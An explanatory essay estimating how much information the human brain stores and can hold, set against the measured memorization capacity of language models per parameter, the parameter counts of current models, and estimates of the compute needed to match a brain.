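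Zheng and Meister calculate that 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would add up to about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the pace of a card-memory champion, but the champion's rate was 17.7 bits per second, which would give 7 gigabytes. Some other rates in their survey are higher, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, and 45 would give 18 gigabytes. They then add the information a person inherits in the genome, which has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, which makes less than a gigabyte in all, even if every base affected the brain. Their total is about 5 gigabytes.

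These are limits on intake, and people forget most of what they take in. A memory champion has to remember a deck of cards for only a few minutes, whereas Landauer tested ordinary people, some of them days later. His estimate of two bits per second is therefore compatible with Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second.

Another rough estimate is similar. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* assumes that the everyday things an average person knows but an encyclopaedia omits are about equal in amount to the encyclopaedia entries the person does not know. The person would then know about as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains, which fits on two CDs of compressed data, or a little over a gigabyte.

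### What the tests miss

All these tests score people against a right answer, but much of what people learn can't easily be scored that way. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure the rate of learning to ride a bicycle. Zheng and Meister leave out dancing because they see no clear way to define its information rate. The tests also miss memories that nobody thinks to ask about, like the smell of a school corridor.

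Sensory input could also change the brain without the person noticing. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the light-detecting cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits per second. If the brain permanently kept even a millionth of that, a lifetime of waking hours would add up to about 300 gigabytes, far more than any behavioural estimate. They consider such storage conceivable but know of no convincing account of it.

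They argue against it using an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised itself. The kittens had seen edges across a range of only about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, and learning that change completely takes log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. They say the other statistics of natural scenes also take few bits to describe, because these are much the same in every part of the visual field. This seems right for edges and colours, but it does not apply to particular things, such as the faces of several hundred acquaintances, which have to be learned one by one.

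The evidence for photographic memory, which would be the clearest counterexample, is thin. In a 1970 report, a woman fused two random-dot images that she had seen with different eyes on different days. Each image had 10,000 dots, and she studied it for two minutes, which implies that she memorized about 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found no later study that supported the result. They also discuss an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have memorized 10,000 bits in a 45-minute flight, or about 4 bits per second.

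### Working back from a language model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimated how much a brain stores by comparing it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asked whether a gaming computer could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a computer has far less memory than the brain has synapses, so his answer depended on how much information those synapses hold.

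GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. Byrnes guessed that engineers could compress them to 100 gigabytes without losing much performance, and that they would still hold about 100 times as much as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and the like. By that estimate, a person's knowledge of these subjects would take up about one gigabyte. He attributed this kind of knowledge to roughly 10% of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he calculated that storing 100 bits per second for 25 years would also come to 10 gigabytes, and even that rate seemed too high to him.

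The factor of 100 is the weakest step, because nobody has measured it. If GPT-3 held only ten times as much knowledge as a person, the same calculation would give 100 gigabytes. Scaling up from 10% of the cortex also relies on sights, sounds and movements taking no more storage than language. Byrnes defends this by pointing to networks that recognise speech, segment images or control robots reasonably well and that would, he believes, compress to less than a gigabyte each. He asks anyone who thinks people store thousands of gigabytes to say what that information would be about.

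One commenter objected that the derivation assumes its conclusion. It treats a 2022 language model as already containing everything that human-level language ability requires, but the hardest part of the question is how much that ability requires. Jacob Cannell, who has written several essays on the computing that brain-like AI would need, made a similar point about a draft. He found it implausible that people store only a hundredth as much about language as GPT-3, since they are more capable.

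Byrnes replied that the human advantage lies mainly in working out how to do new things, which he credits to how the brain learns rather than to what it has stored. He accepts that some of this ability could be stored as general lessons about how to learn, but thinks this part is small. The objection still has force because, even if GPT-3 knows more facts than any person, that does not show how many bits a person's better understanding takes up.

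In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Solomon Shereshevsky and Kim Peek. Peek had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text would take up about 3 gigabytes if Peek's brain stored it efficiently, and possibly much more if it did not. Peek had also memorised phone books, which are hard to compress.

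Even if the reports about Peek are accurate, they do not rule out the original figure of 10 gigabytes. If a book has 500,000 characters, at the one bit per character that Zheng and Meister use for English, then 9,000 books come to about 0.6 gigabytes. At the reading rates they use, he could have read that much in a few years of non-stop reading. His case is also better evidence of how much a brain can hold than of how much most people remember, since few adults have memorised even one book.

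### Three to six powers of ten

The table compares these estimates with the 7 × 10¹⁴ bits that the neocortex's 150 trillion synapses could hold at 4.7 bits each.

| Estimate | Stored information | Capacity divided by stored information |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 0.125 GB | 700,000 (10⁵·⁸) |
| Zheng and Meister, intake in 100 years | 4 GB | 22,000 (10⁴·³) |
| Byrnes, 2023 limit | 10 GB | 8,800 (10³·⁹) |
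| Byrnes, 2024 limit | 100 GB | 880 (10²·⁹) |

The capacity is therefore a thousand to a million times the stored information. If each synapse held only one bit, as the mouse cortex data suggest, the gap would shrink by less than a factor of ten. Counting synapses outside the neocortex, or the information in the wiring, would widen it.

Why the gap is so large matters for AI. A machine could do without the extra capacity if most of it makes up for weaknesses that only biological hardware has, but it may need that capacity if thinking or learning depends on it.

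### Noise, duplicates and spare room

Merkle thought the brain was highly redundant, and a commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that it needs extra synapses because neurons fire unreliably and sometimes die. Zheng and Meister disagree, noting that a single optic nerve fibre can time its signals to within a millisecond and that a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as well as the whole monkey can. They also find few duplicate neurons. Many types of neuron in a fruit fly exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain. In people, even a small stroke in the visual cortex can cause blindness in part of the field of view.

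Most of that evidence is about how neurons transmit signals, and synapses could still store the same information several times over. But correcting errors takes fewer copies than would be needed to explain the gap. If each copy of a bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among 11 copies is wrong only about three times in 10,000. That accounts for a factor of about ten. Another factor of ten might come from how neurons combine inputs, since some models of the cortex assume that about ten neighbouring synapses must be active together to have an effect. Together these would cover a factor of about 100, which is still less than Byrnes's 880.

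The brain may also have to learn the same thing separately in many places. An artificial image network usually has one small set of parameters for detecting an edge and applies it to every part of the picture. The visual cortex cannot do this, because a synapse works only where it is. Zheng and Meister describe about 10,000 modules in the primary visual cortex, each with some 100,000 neurons, that analyse different patches of the scene. If every module had to learn to detect edges separately, the cortex would store the same information 10,000 times. Genes may specify some of this circuitry at thousands of sites at once, but the copies would still be redundant.

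A factor of 10,000 would be more than enough for vision. But Byrnes puts the visual cortex at only 18% of the neocortex, so leaving out all its synapses would reduce the estimated capacity by less than a fifth. He has no similarly neat explanation for most of the rest.

A synapse computes as well as stores, which suggests a broader version of the idea. If one piece of knowledge has to take part in 1,000 different calculations, Byrnes suggests, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. A chip can store a number in one place and reuse it, but a synapse's strength cannot be sent elsewhere for another calculation, and Carlsmith's estimates assume that an average synapse passes on a signal at most about once a second. This explanation could apply to the whole cortex, and could account for most of the gap if each fact had 1,000 uses. However, that number is only an example, and nobody seems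 to have counted how many synapses hold the same fact.

Spare capacity may also help with learning. When Byrnes corrected his post in 2024, he wrote that he had confused the information a system stores with the information it could store. He now thinks only a small part of the cortex's capacity holds what a person believes about the world. The rest would track a huge number of other hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case enough evidence slowly builds up for one to be taken seriously. A smaller store would have to discard most of these hypotheses before the evidence arrived.

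This account fits experience with artificial networks, where developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes thinks the large model needs its extra parameters while training is still establishing which patterns are real, and can lose them afterwards. He does not estimate how much spare room a brain would need, so the account may explain the whole gap or only a little of it. It also makes the behavioural estimates harder to interpret, because a faint record of evidence for an unlikely hypothesis is information too, but a memory test would almost never detect it.

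An AI might need this extra storage only if it kept learning on the job. Byrnes considers such learning essential for human-level AI, but he guesses that weak hypotheses matter for less than 1% of the signals passing through synapses, and that a much smaller, compressed store could handle the rest. Cannell thinks the brain's size helps it learn from little data, a tradeoff that affects the cost of training a brain-sized model.

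### Compression against computation

Cannell's main objection to the 10-gigabyte estimate is that it measures the information in a brain rather than the number of synapses needed to use it. He agrees that the information may be far smaller than the synapse count suggests, but argues that a compressed store takes more computation to use, so a brain that has to think quickly and on little energy will spread its knowledge over many more synapses than the information requires. Landauer speculated along similar lines in 1986 that people can retrieve facts flexibly because their hardware capacity is so much larger than what they store.

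A table of square numbers trades space for speed. It contains no more information than the rule for squaring and takes up far more room, but looking up 7,316² is quicker than working it out. Cannell's own example is a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene. The network is very compact, but it has to use all its parameters to find the colour of a single point. A tree-shaped index of the same scene is much larger but finds the point in a few steps. He believes GPT-3 is like the compact network and the brain's language areas are like the index.

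He overstates the case when he says efficient circuits are "never" also compact. An image network that stores its edge detector once does exactly as many multiplications as one that stores 10,000 copies, so removing the duplicates adds no arithmetic. The tradeoff between storage and compute applies only where compression forces a system to recompute something it could have stored.

Byrnes tested Cannell's argument by comparing operations. If GPT-3 is compressed and the brain is not, the brain should need far fewer operations for the same amount of thinking. He assumed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the cortex, assigned 10% of that to the kind of work GPT-3 does, and allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought, which gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimated that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Contrary to the argument's prediction, GPT-3 therefore seemed to do about ten times as much thinking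 per FLOP as the brain.

The factor of ten is uncertain. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a forward pass through GPT-3 takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and adding the backward pass triples that to about 10¹². This reduces the advantage to about threefold, unless one counts only the forward pass on the grounds that thinking does not require learning. The 0.3 seconds is fairly reasonable, because a person speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute says about 0.8 words in that time, roughly the one token that GPT-3 produces in a pass.

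Cannell answered with his own count. He estimated about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for both of GPT-3's passes and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain's language areas over the same 0.3 seconds, and called the two roughly equal within the uncertainty. But he argued that GPT-3 was the wrong comparison, because the language areas reach their ability from perhaps a hundredth of the training data, and an ordinary network would have to be much larger than GPT-3 to do that. If it were 100 times larger, a forward pass would take 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, ten to a hundred times his estimate for the brain. By that comparison, the brain's many synapses do save it operations.

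So Cannell and Byrnes disagree mostly about what the brain's language areas are equivalent to. Cannell cites brain-imaging studies in which activity in these areas resembles activity inside language models, and concludes that both do much the same computation. Byrnes thinks such studies would find a resemblance even between systems of different design. He points out that a plain network and one with shared edge detectors would learn similar features in similar layers, yet one needs far more data than the other. He does not think a larger GPT-3 would explain what people can do, so he sees no reason to assume the brain makes the savings. Cannell persuaded him to lower his confidence a little, but he still gave a 75% chance that a 2023 gaming computer would be enough.

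Even if Cannell is right about the brain, the reasons it saves operations may not apply to machines. He often stresses that the brain uses only about 20 watts. Byrnes calculates that a chip drawing a thousand times as much would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than the minimum wage where he lives. Byrnes came to take the objection about memory bandwidth more seriously.

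## What a language model's parameters can hold, set beside the brain

Byrnes based his estimate of human memory on a guess that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes without losing its knowledge. Researchers have since measured the storage capacity of small language models at between two and four bits per parameter. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold 44 gigabytes at two bits each and 79 gigabytes at 3.6 bits, so his guess was a little high but about the right size. The same measurements allow a rough comparison between the brain and today's much larger models.

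### Measuring capacity with random data

A model's file size sets an upper limit on its capacity, but a 16-bit parameter may hold far less than 16 bits of information. Researchers measure how much it holds by training models on random data. This data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Ordinary text is unsuitable because a model can often predict a sentence it has never seen.

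Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so each string carries 704. They then calculated how many bits it would take to specify the strings using the trained model's predictions. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, specifying that token takes one bit instead of 11, a saving of ten. The total saving over all the strings is the amount the model has memorised. This amount rose as the researchers added strings and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

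The models were transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and all of a person's details came to about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. In the main experiment, the wording of a biography changed each time it appeared, so the model had to learn the facts and not just the sentences.

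Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. This fell to one bit when they saw each fact only 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store nearly four million of these biographies.

The gap between two bits and 3.6 probably comes from differences in the task and the training. Morris and colleagues had their models memorise fixed strings, which may be easier to store than facts in changing words. Many of the strings also appeared more often than the facts did. Training ran for a million steps with 2,048 strings at a time, so each string in a set of one million appeared about 2,000 times. In a set of eight million, each appeared only about 256 times, and a model trained on that set memorised little more than half as much as the same model trained on smaller sets. Morris and colleagues expected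 it to catch up with more training.

Models trained on ordinary web text probably store rare facts less efficiently than either figure suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing the biographies with junk text that made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the facts were seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when they were seen 1,000 times. Putting a website name such as wikipedia.org in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, because the model learned which source contained the useful facts.

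In other tests by the same researchers, rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture of experts with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters, even though the mixture used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Capacity therefore depends much more on total parameters than on active ones.

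### Counting the embedding table

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to show that transformers can store far more than two bits per parameter. The researchers looked for the smallest single-layer transformer that could memorise *N* random facts without error. They varied the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris is the capital of France", and the model had to name the object when given the other two.

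Memorising 45 facts took an average width of 3.3, and memorising 49,920 took 19. The number of facts rose more than a thousandfold while the width rose less than sixfold. The formula that fitted best was

width ≈ 2.76 × ln(*N* + 81) − 10.1,

so once *N* is large, each doubling of the facts adds only about two to the width.

A layer of width 19 has 4,617 parameters. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, since each object is one of 16,640 possibilities and so takes 14 bits. Storing all of them in the layer would take about 150 bits per parameter, but a parameter has only 16 or 32 bits, so most of the information has to be stored elsewhere.

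It is in the embedding table, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own row of numbers. Researchers usually count this table separately, because its size depends on the vocabulary. In this experiment every subject and object had its own token, so the table grew along with the facts. For the largest dataset it had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or 316,000 parameters, which was 99% of the network. Counting all the parameters gives

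700,000 bits / 321,000 parameters ≈ 2.2 bits per parameter.

For the six largest datasets, the figure was between 2.04 and 2.19 and seemed to be levelling off. This is close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found, although the new study allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Basareh and colleagues' own count of total parameters gives little support for their suggestion that language models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates indicated.

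Large language models cannot rely on the embedding table in this way, because their vocabulary is fixed and they have to store facts about far more things than it has tokens. Another experiment in the same study suggests that this lowers their capacity only slightly. The researchers kept 9,216 facts but cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192 by using fewer subjects and more relations. The width needed rose from 6 to 45, and the table's share of the parameters fell from 99% to about a quarter, so the layers had to store most of the information. By the study's numbers, capacity per total parameter fell only from 2.2 to 1.8 bits. Adding layers gave a similar result: a 16-layer network of width 8 memorised 4,850 facts, which works out to 1.9 bits per total parameter.

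*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise *N* labels with only about √*N* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. This doesn't get around the limit, because each parameter then needs about √*N* bits of precision. A million yes-or-no labels would take roughly 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, which is still a million bits in total and far more precision than ordinary 16-bit parameters have.

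### How large current models are

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish the models' sizes. Alibaba's largest, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active, according to an NVIDIA guide to running it. It seems to be the largest open-weight model so far, or close to it. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion in total and 49 billion active.

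| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 79 GB |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 180 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 473 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,080 GB |

The developers of the leading closed models do not disclose parameter counts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tried to estimate them from how many facts the models know. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The hardest include naming the research field and one real work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations.

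Li gave the test to 93 open-weight models of known size, the largest being DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points, so a closed model's size can be estimated from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which implies about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Even that range may be too narrow, because Li had only two models to calibrate estimates above a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates models that decline to answer when unsure. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, far below earlier models in the same series, and Li attributes the low estimate to more frequent refusals.

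In the same test, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores among mixtures of experts and active parameters for 41%, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Among models released from September 2023 to June 2026, newer ones did hardly any better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small models have quickly caught up with older large ones. Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but arbitrary facts cannot. For example, if a university could have been founded in any year from 1500 to 2025, storing the year takes about nine bits, and better training will not reduce that. At two bits per parameter, that is four or five parameters.

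The number of such facts in the world is much harder to estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li believe a model with 7 billion parameters could store everything in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, because they think those 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They did not measure this figure, which works out to about 0.7 bits per word. Li cites an estimate by other researchers that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, that would be 70 times as much information. Wikidata covers many things that Wikipedia leaves out, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

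### A 3,000-fold gap and a 44-year forecast

Shortly before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, a commenter on an internet forum complained that forecasts based on the brain dealt almost entirely with computation and neglected storage. The commenter's own rough estimate put the capacity of the human cortex about 3,000 times above GPT-3's:

(1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 50 bits) / (1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters × 16 bits) ≈ 2,700.

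Of the 50 bits, 16 are for a synapse's strength, assuming it holds as much information as a parameter, and 34 identify the neuron the synapse leads to. The commenter included the wiring because the brain removes synapses it does not use, so the existence of a synapse is informative. By contrast, a model's parameters sit in a fixed arrangement that contains almost no information.

The numerator and denominator of the commenter's ratio are both too high, and the two errors largely cancel out. A synapse's strength holds about 4.7 bits, according to measurements, and its wiring adds at most 23 bits, or about 8.5 if connections are mostly local. A parameter takes up 16 bits of storage but holds about 3.6 bits of information. With these numbers, the brain holds 1,100 times as much as GPT-3 if only synapse strengths count, and 3,100 to 6,600 times as much if all the wiring counts too.

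The forecast has held up less well. The commenter noted that the memory of a leading AI chip had grown from 32 gigabytes in 2017 to 80 in 2022, and calculated that closing the gap at this rate would take about 44 years. The chips in the GB300 systems introduced in 2025 have 288 gigabytes each, 3.6 times as much as the H100 had three years earlier. A 2,700-fold increase would take about 18 years at that pace, or 29 at the average pace since 2017.

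However, the memory of a single chip never limited the size of models, because developers divide large models among many chips. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than any one chip of its time could hold. The growth in model size is a more direct measure. The commenter thought this growth had nearly stopped, because research in 2022 had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of training text.

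The forecast was wrong about total parameters. Qwen3.8-Max has 14 times as many as GPT-3, which came out six years earlier. If this pace continued, the rest of the 2,700-fold gap between GPT-3 and the brain would close in about 12 years. But the forecast was right about active parameters, which have fallen from 175 billion in GPT-3 to 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, so each token takes less arithmetic.

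Neither pace is a reliable guide to the next decade, since each comes from only two or three data points and leaves out cost. Another participant in the discussion proposed spending 3,000 times as much on training, but that would not pay for a model 3,000 times larger if the larger model also needed more training text.

### A trillion parameters beside one brain

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 could hold 3.8 × 10¹² bits, or 473 gigabytes. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of two bits per parameter, it could hold 263 gigabytes. The table compares both capacities with estimates of what a brain can hold and what a person remembers.

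| Estimate for a person | Size | Model at 3.6 bits per parameter | Model at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the neocortex, 4.7 bits per synapse | 88,000 GB | brain 190 times larger | brain 340 times larger |
| Capacity of the neocortex, 1 bit per synapse | 19,000 GB | brain 40 times larger | brain 70 times larger |
| Stored information, Byrnes's 2024 limit | 100 GB | model 5 times larger | model 3 times larger |
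| Stored information, Byrnes's 2023 limit | 10 GB | model 47 times larger | model 26 times larger |
| Lifetime intake, Zheng and Meister | 4 GB | model 120 times larger | model 66 times larger |
| Stored information, Landauer | 0.125 GB | model 3,800 times larger | model 2,100 times larger |

The brain's storage capacity is far larger than the model's, although people seem to remember less than the model can hold. With Qwen3.8-Max, the gap in storage capacity narrows to about 80 times. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need nearly 200 trillion parameters to match the brain's 88,000 gigabytes.

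The model's lead over human memory is less certain than the table implies if we use Byrnes's higher limit. The table compares the model's capacity with the information a person stores, but a real model may not fill its capacity. If it stores mostly rare facts at one bit per parameter, it holds 131 gigabytes. Subtracting the loss Allen-Zhu and Li measured for mixtures of experts leaves about 100 gigabytes, the same as Byrnes's limit for a person. Even then, the model would hold about 800 times Landauer's figure.

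Applying the 3.6-bit figure to Mistral Large 4 is also an extrapolation, because the figure comes from networks with at most 20 million parameters, about 50,000 times fewer. Li's scores rise steadily with model size up to 1.6 trillion parameters, which suggests that large models keep storing more facts as they grow, but the test does not measure bits.

### Whether a parameter is worth a synapse

The 190-fold figure compares two different kinds of measurement. The 4.7 bits per synapse measure how finely a brain can set a synapse, whereas the 3.6 bits per parameter measure how much a trained network can learn and reproduce. The equivalent of the 4.7 bits is the 16 bits that each parameter takes up, and on that basis the brain's capacity is only 42 times that of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model. The closest equivalent of the 3.6 bits is Gardner's limit of two bits per synapse, which makes the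 brain's capacity 79 times the model's. The brain's capacity is much larger on either basis because it has 143 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text. According to Kajitsuka and Sato, this is why the number of parameters it needs hardly depends on the text's length, whereas a plain feed-forward network needs separate parameters for each position. The brain resembles the plain network in this respect, so it may need many synapses to do what one shared parameter does. Unlike a parameter, though, a synapse can change in strength for a few seconds or for years, and the brain can remove it and grow another elsewhere.

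Comparing performance avoids some of these difficulties. Byrnes assigned roughly 10% of the cortex to the kind of knowledge GPT-3 has, which would be about 15 trillion synapses. If Qwen3.8-Max handles language and general knowledge at least as well as a person does, its 2.4 trillion parameters are at least equivalent to those synapses, and each parameter is equivalent to at least six synapses on average.

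The number of synapses one parameter can match depends on training, however. If Cannell is right that a network trained on only as much text as a person gets would have to be much larger, a parameter matches fewer synapses when data is scarce. Nobody has measured how many fewer, so the assumption that a brain-sized model has one parameter per synapse is largely a convention.

### Why models recall more facts than people

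Language models can recall facts that almost nobody outside a small group would know. Li has long tested new models by asking about Hackergame, a yearly computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenges from the 2023 contest.

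How fast people take in information seems to limit how many facts they know. Storage cannot explain why they know fewer than the models do, because the brain has much more capacity. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, a person would need 12,000 years to take in the 473 gigabytes that a 1.05-trillion-parameter model can hold. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would get through about 10 billion words, or 15 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of what Trinity Large was trained on.

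Models need that much text partly because they store a fact efficiently only after hundreds of exposures, while a person can remember a striking fact after hearing it once. Web text repeats well-known facts often enough. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through a large collection of web pages would show a model the capital of the United States a million times.

Training also favors storing trivia, because it adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction of every token, including those in the name of an obscure challenge. People mostly remember what they find useful or interesting, and much of what they learn is not written facts.

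The way networks generalise may also play a part. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models at first memorised individual passages. Once the text contained more information than a model could hold, the model stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. The researchers mention a theory that a full network has to save space by finding what its examples have in common.

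It is unclear whether a brain is under the same pressure to find patterns. If it takes in 4 gigabytes in a lifetime, it could store all of it without looking for any. But if it learns from the raw signal of the eyes, it has to discard or summarise nearly everything, because one eye's cone cells can send over 3,000 times more data in a lifetime than the neocortex could hold.

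## Running a brain-sized model: arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

A model with 100 trillion parameters would be about 40 times as large as Qwen3.8-Max. A machine running it would have to do the arithmetic, hold all the parameters in memory and read them fast enough to be useful. On current chips, the arithmetic is the easiest of these requirements to meet.

### Estimates of the arithmetic

Published estimates of the computing speed needed to match a brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Much of the spread comes from how much biological detail each author wants a computer to reproduce. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second if the emulation covers only the pulses between neurons, 10²² if it covers the electrical activity within each cell, and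 10²⁵ if it also covers the cell's chemistry. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with parts of the brain on similar narrow tasks and concluded that less than 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough.

Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his longer report, he compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge already on the river. The number of bricks in that bridge is certainly enough, but a better design might use fewer.

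He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons. Events inside a cell affect a task only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a computer that reproduces the signals could leave out most of the biology. Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that a pulse reaches each one between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Handling a pulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP. One is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total, and the rest leaves room for more complicated effects. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

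(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

With 10¹¹ neurons, the same range also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s for combining each neuron's inputs. A million FLOP/s would be enough to model the electrical currents behind each pulse, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

Learning is a larger source of uncertainty. Carlsmith thinks the compute it requires probably falls within the same range, partly because the changes involved are often slower than the pulses. David Dalrymple, one of the experts he interviewed, has argued for about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ in total, because he believes complicated chemistry inside the neuron governs how synapses change. His estimate would be much lower for a brain that only used what it had already learned. Brains also signal through other chemicals,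 cells other than neurons, and local electric fields. Carlsmith doubts that these add much to the total, since each is slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary pulses, or has no clear connection to performance.

The requirement could still exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If precise timing matters, a computer might have to update every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a pulse arrives, requiring 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates. One research group built an artificial network that imitates a single neuron, and Carlsmith estimates that a brain made of such networks could take 10²¹ FLOP/s.

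Noise and duplication among neurons, however, suggest that a computer need not model each one separately. The brain had to evolve from slow, unreliable parts that fit in a skull and use little energy, with no chance to start again from a new design. Counting parts can also badly overstate what a device computes. Byrnes gives the example of a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes far more work than multiplying them directly. In 2025 he added the real case of a programmer who struggled to make a 3-gigahertz PC reproduce the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz games console, with perfect accuracy. Less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

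Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones. Byrnes goes further, preferring 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ and one FLOP per pulse to 100, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He would then divide by another 100 for a program that uses the brain's learning methods without simulating its neurons, though he admits he has no justification for that factor.

Another of Carlsmith's methods starts with a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales up its computing needs to the whole brain. Moravec assumed that the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The rest of the brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina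 does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object will go. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his range is too low, because nobody has shown that what the retina does requires networks that large.

Scaling up from the visual cortex gives a lower estimate of the brain's compute. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures per second that a person can recognise. If the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, scaling by neuron count gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is almost certainly too low, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects, and the networks Carlsmith considered made errors that people don't.

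Physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computation. At body temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so the brain's 20 watts would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most that many FLOP per second. This limit is probably very loose because, as Byrnes points out, a pulse uses energy along the whole axon just to move one bit from one end to the other. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

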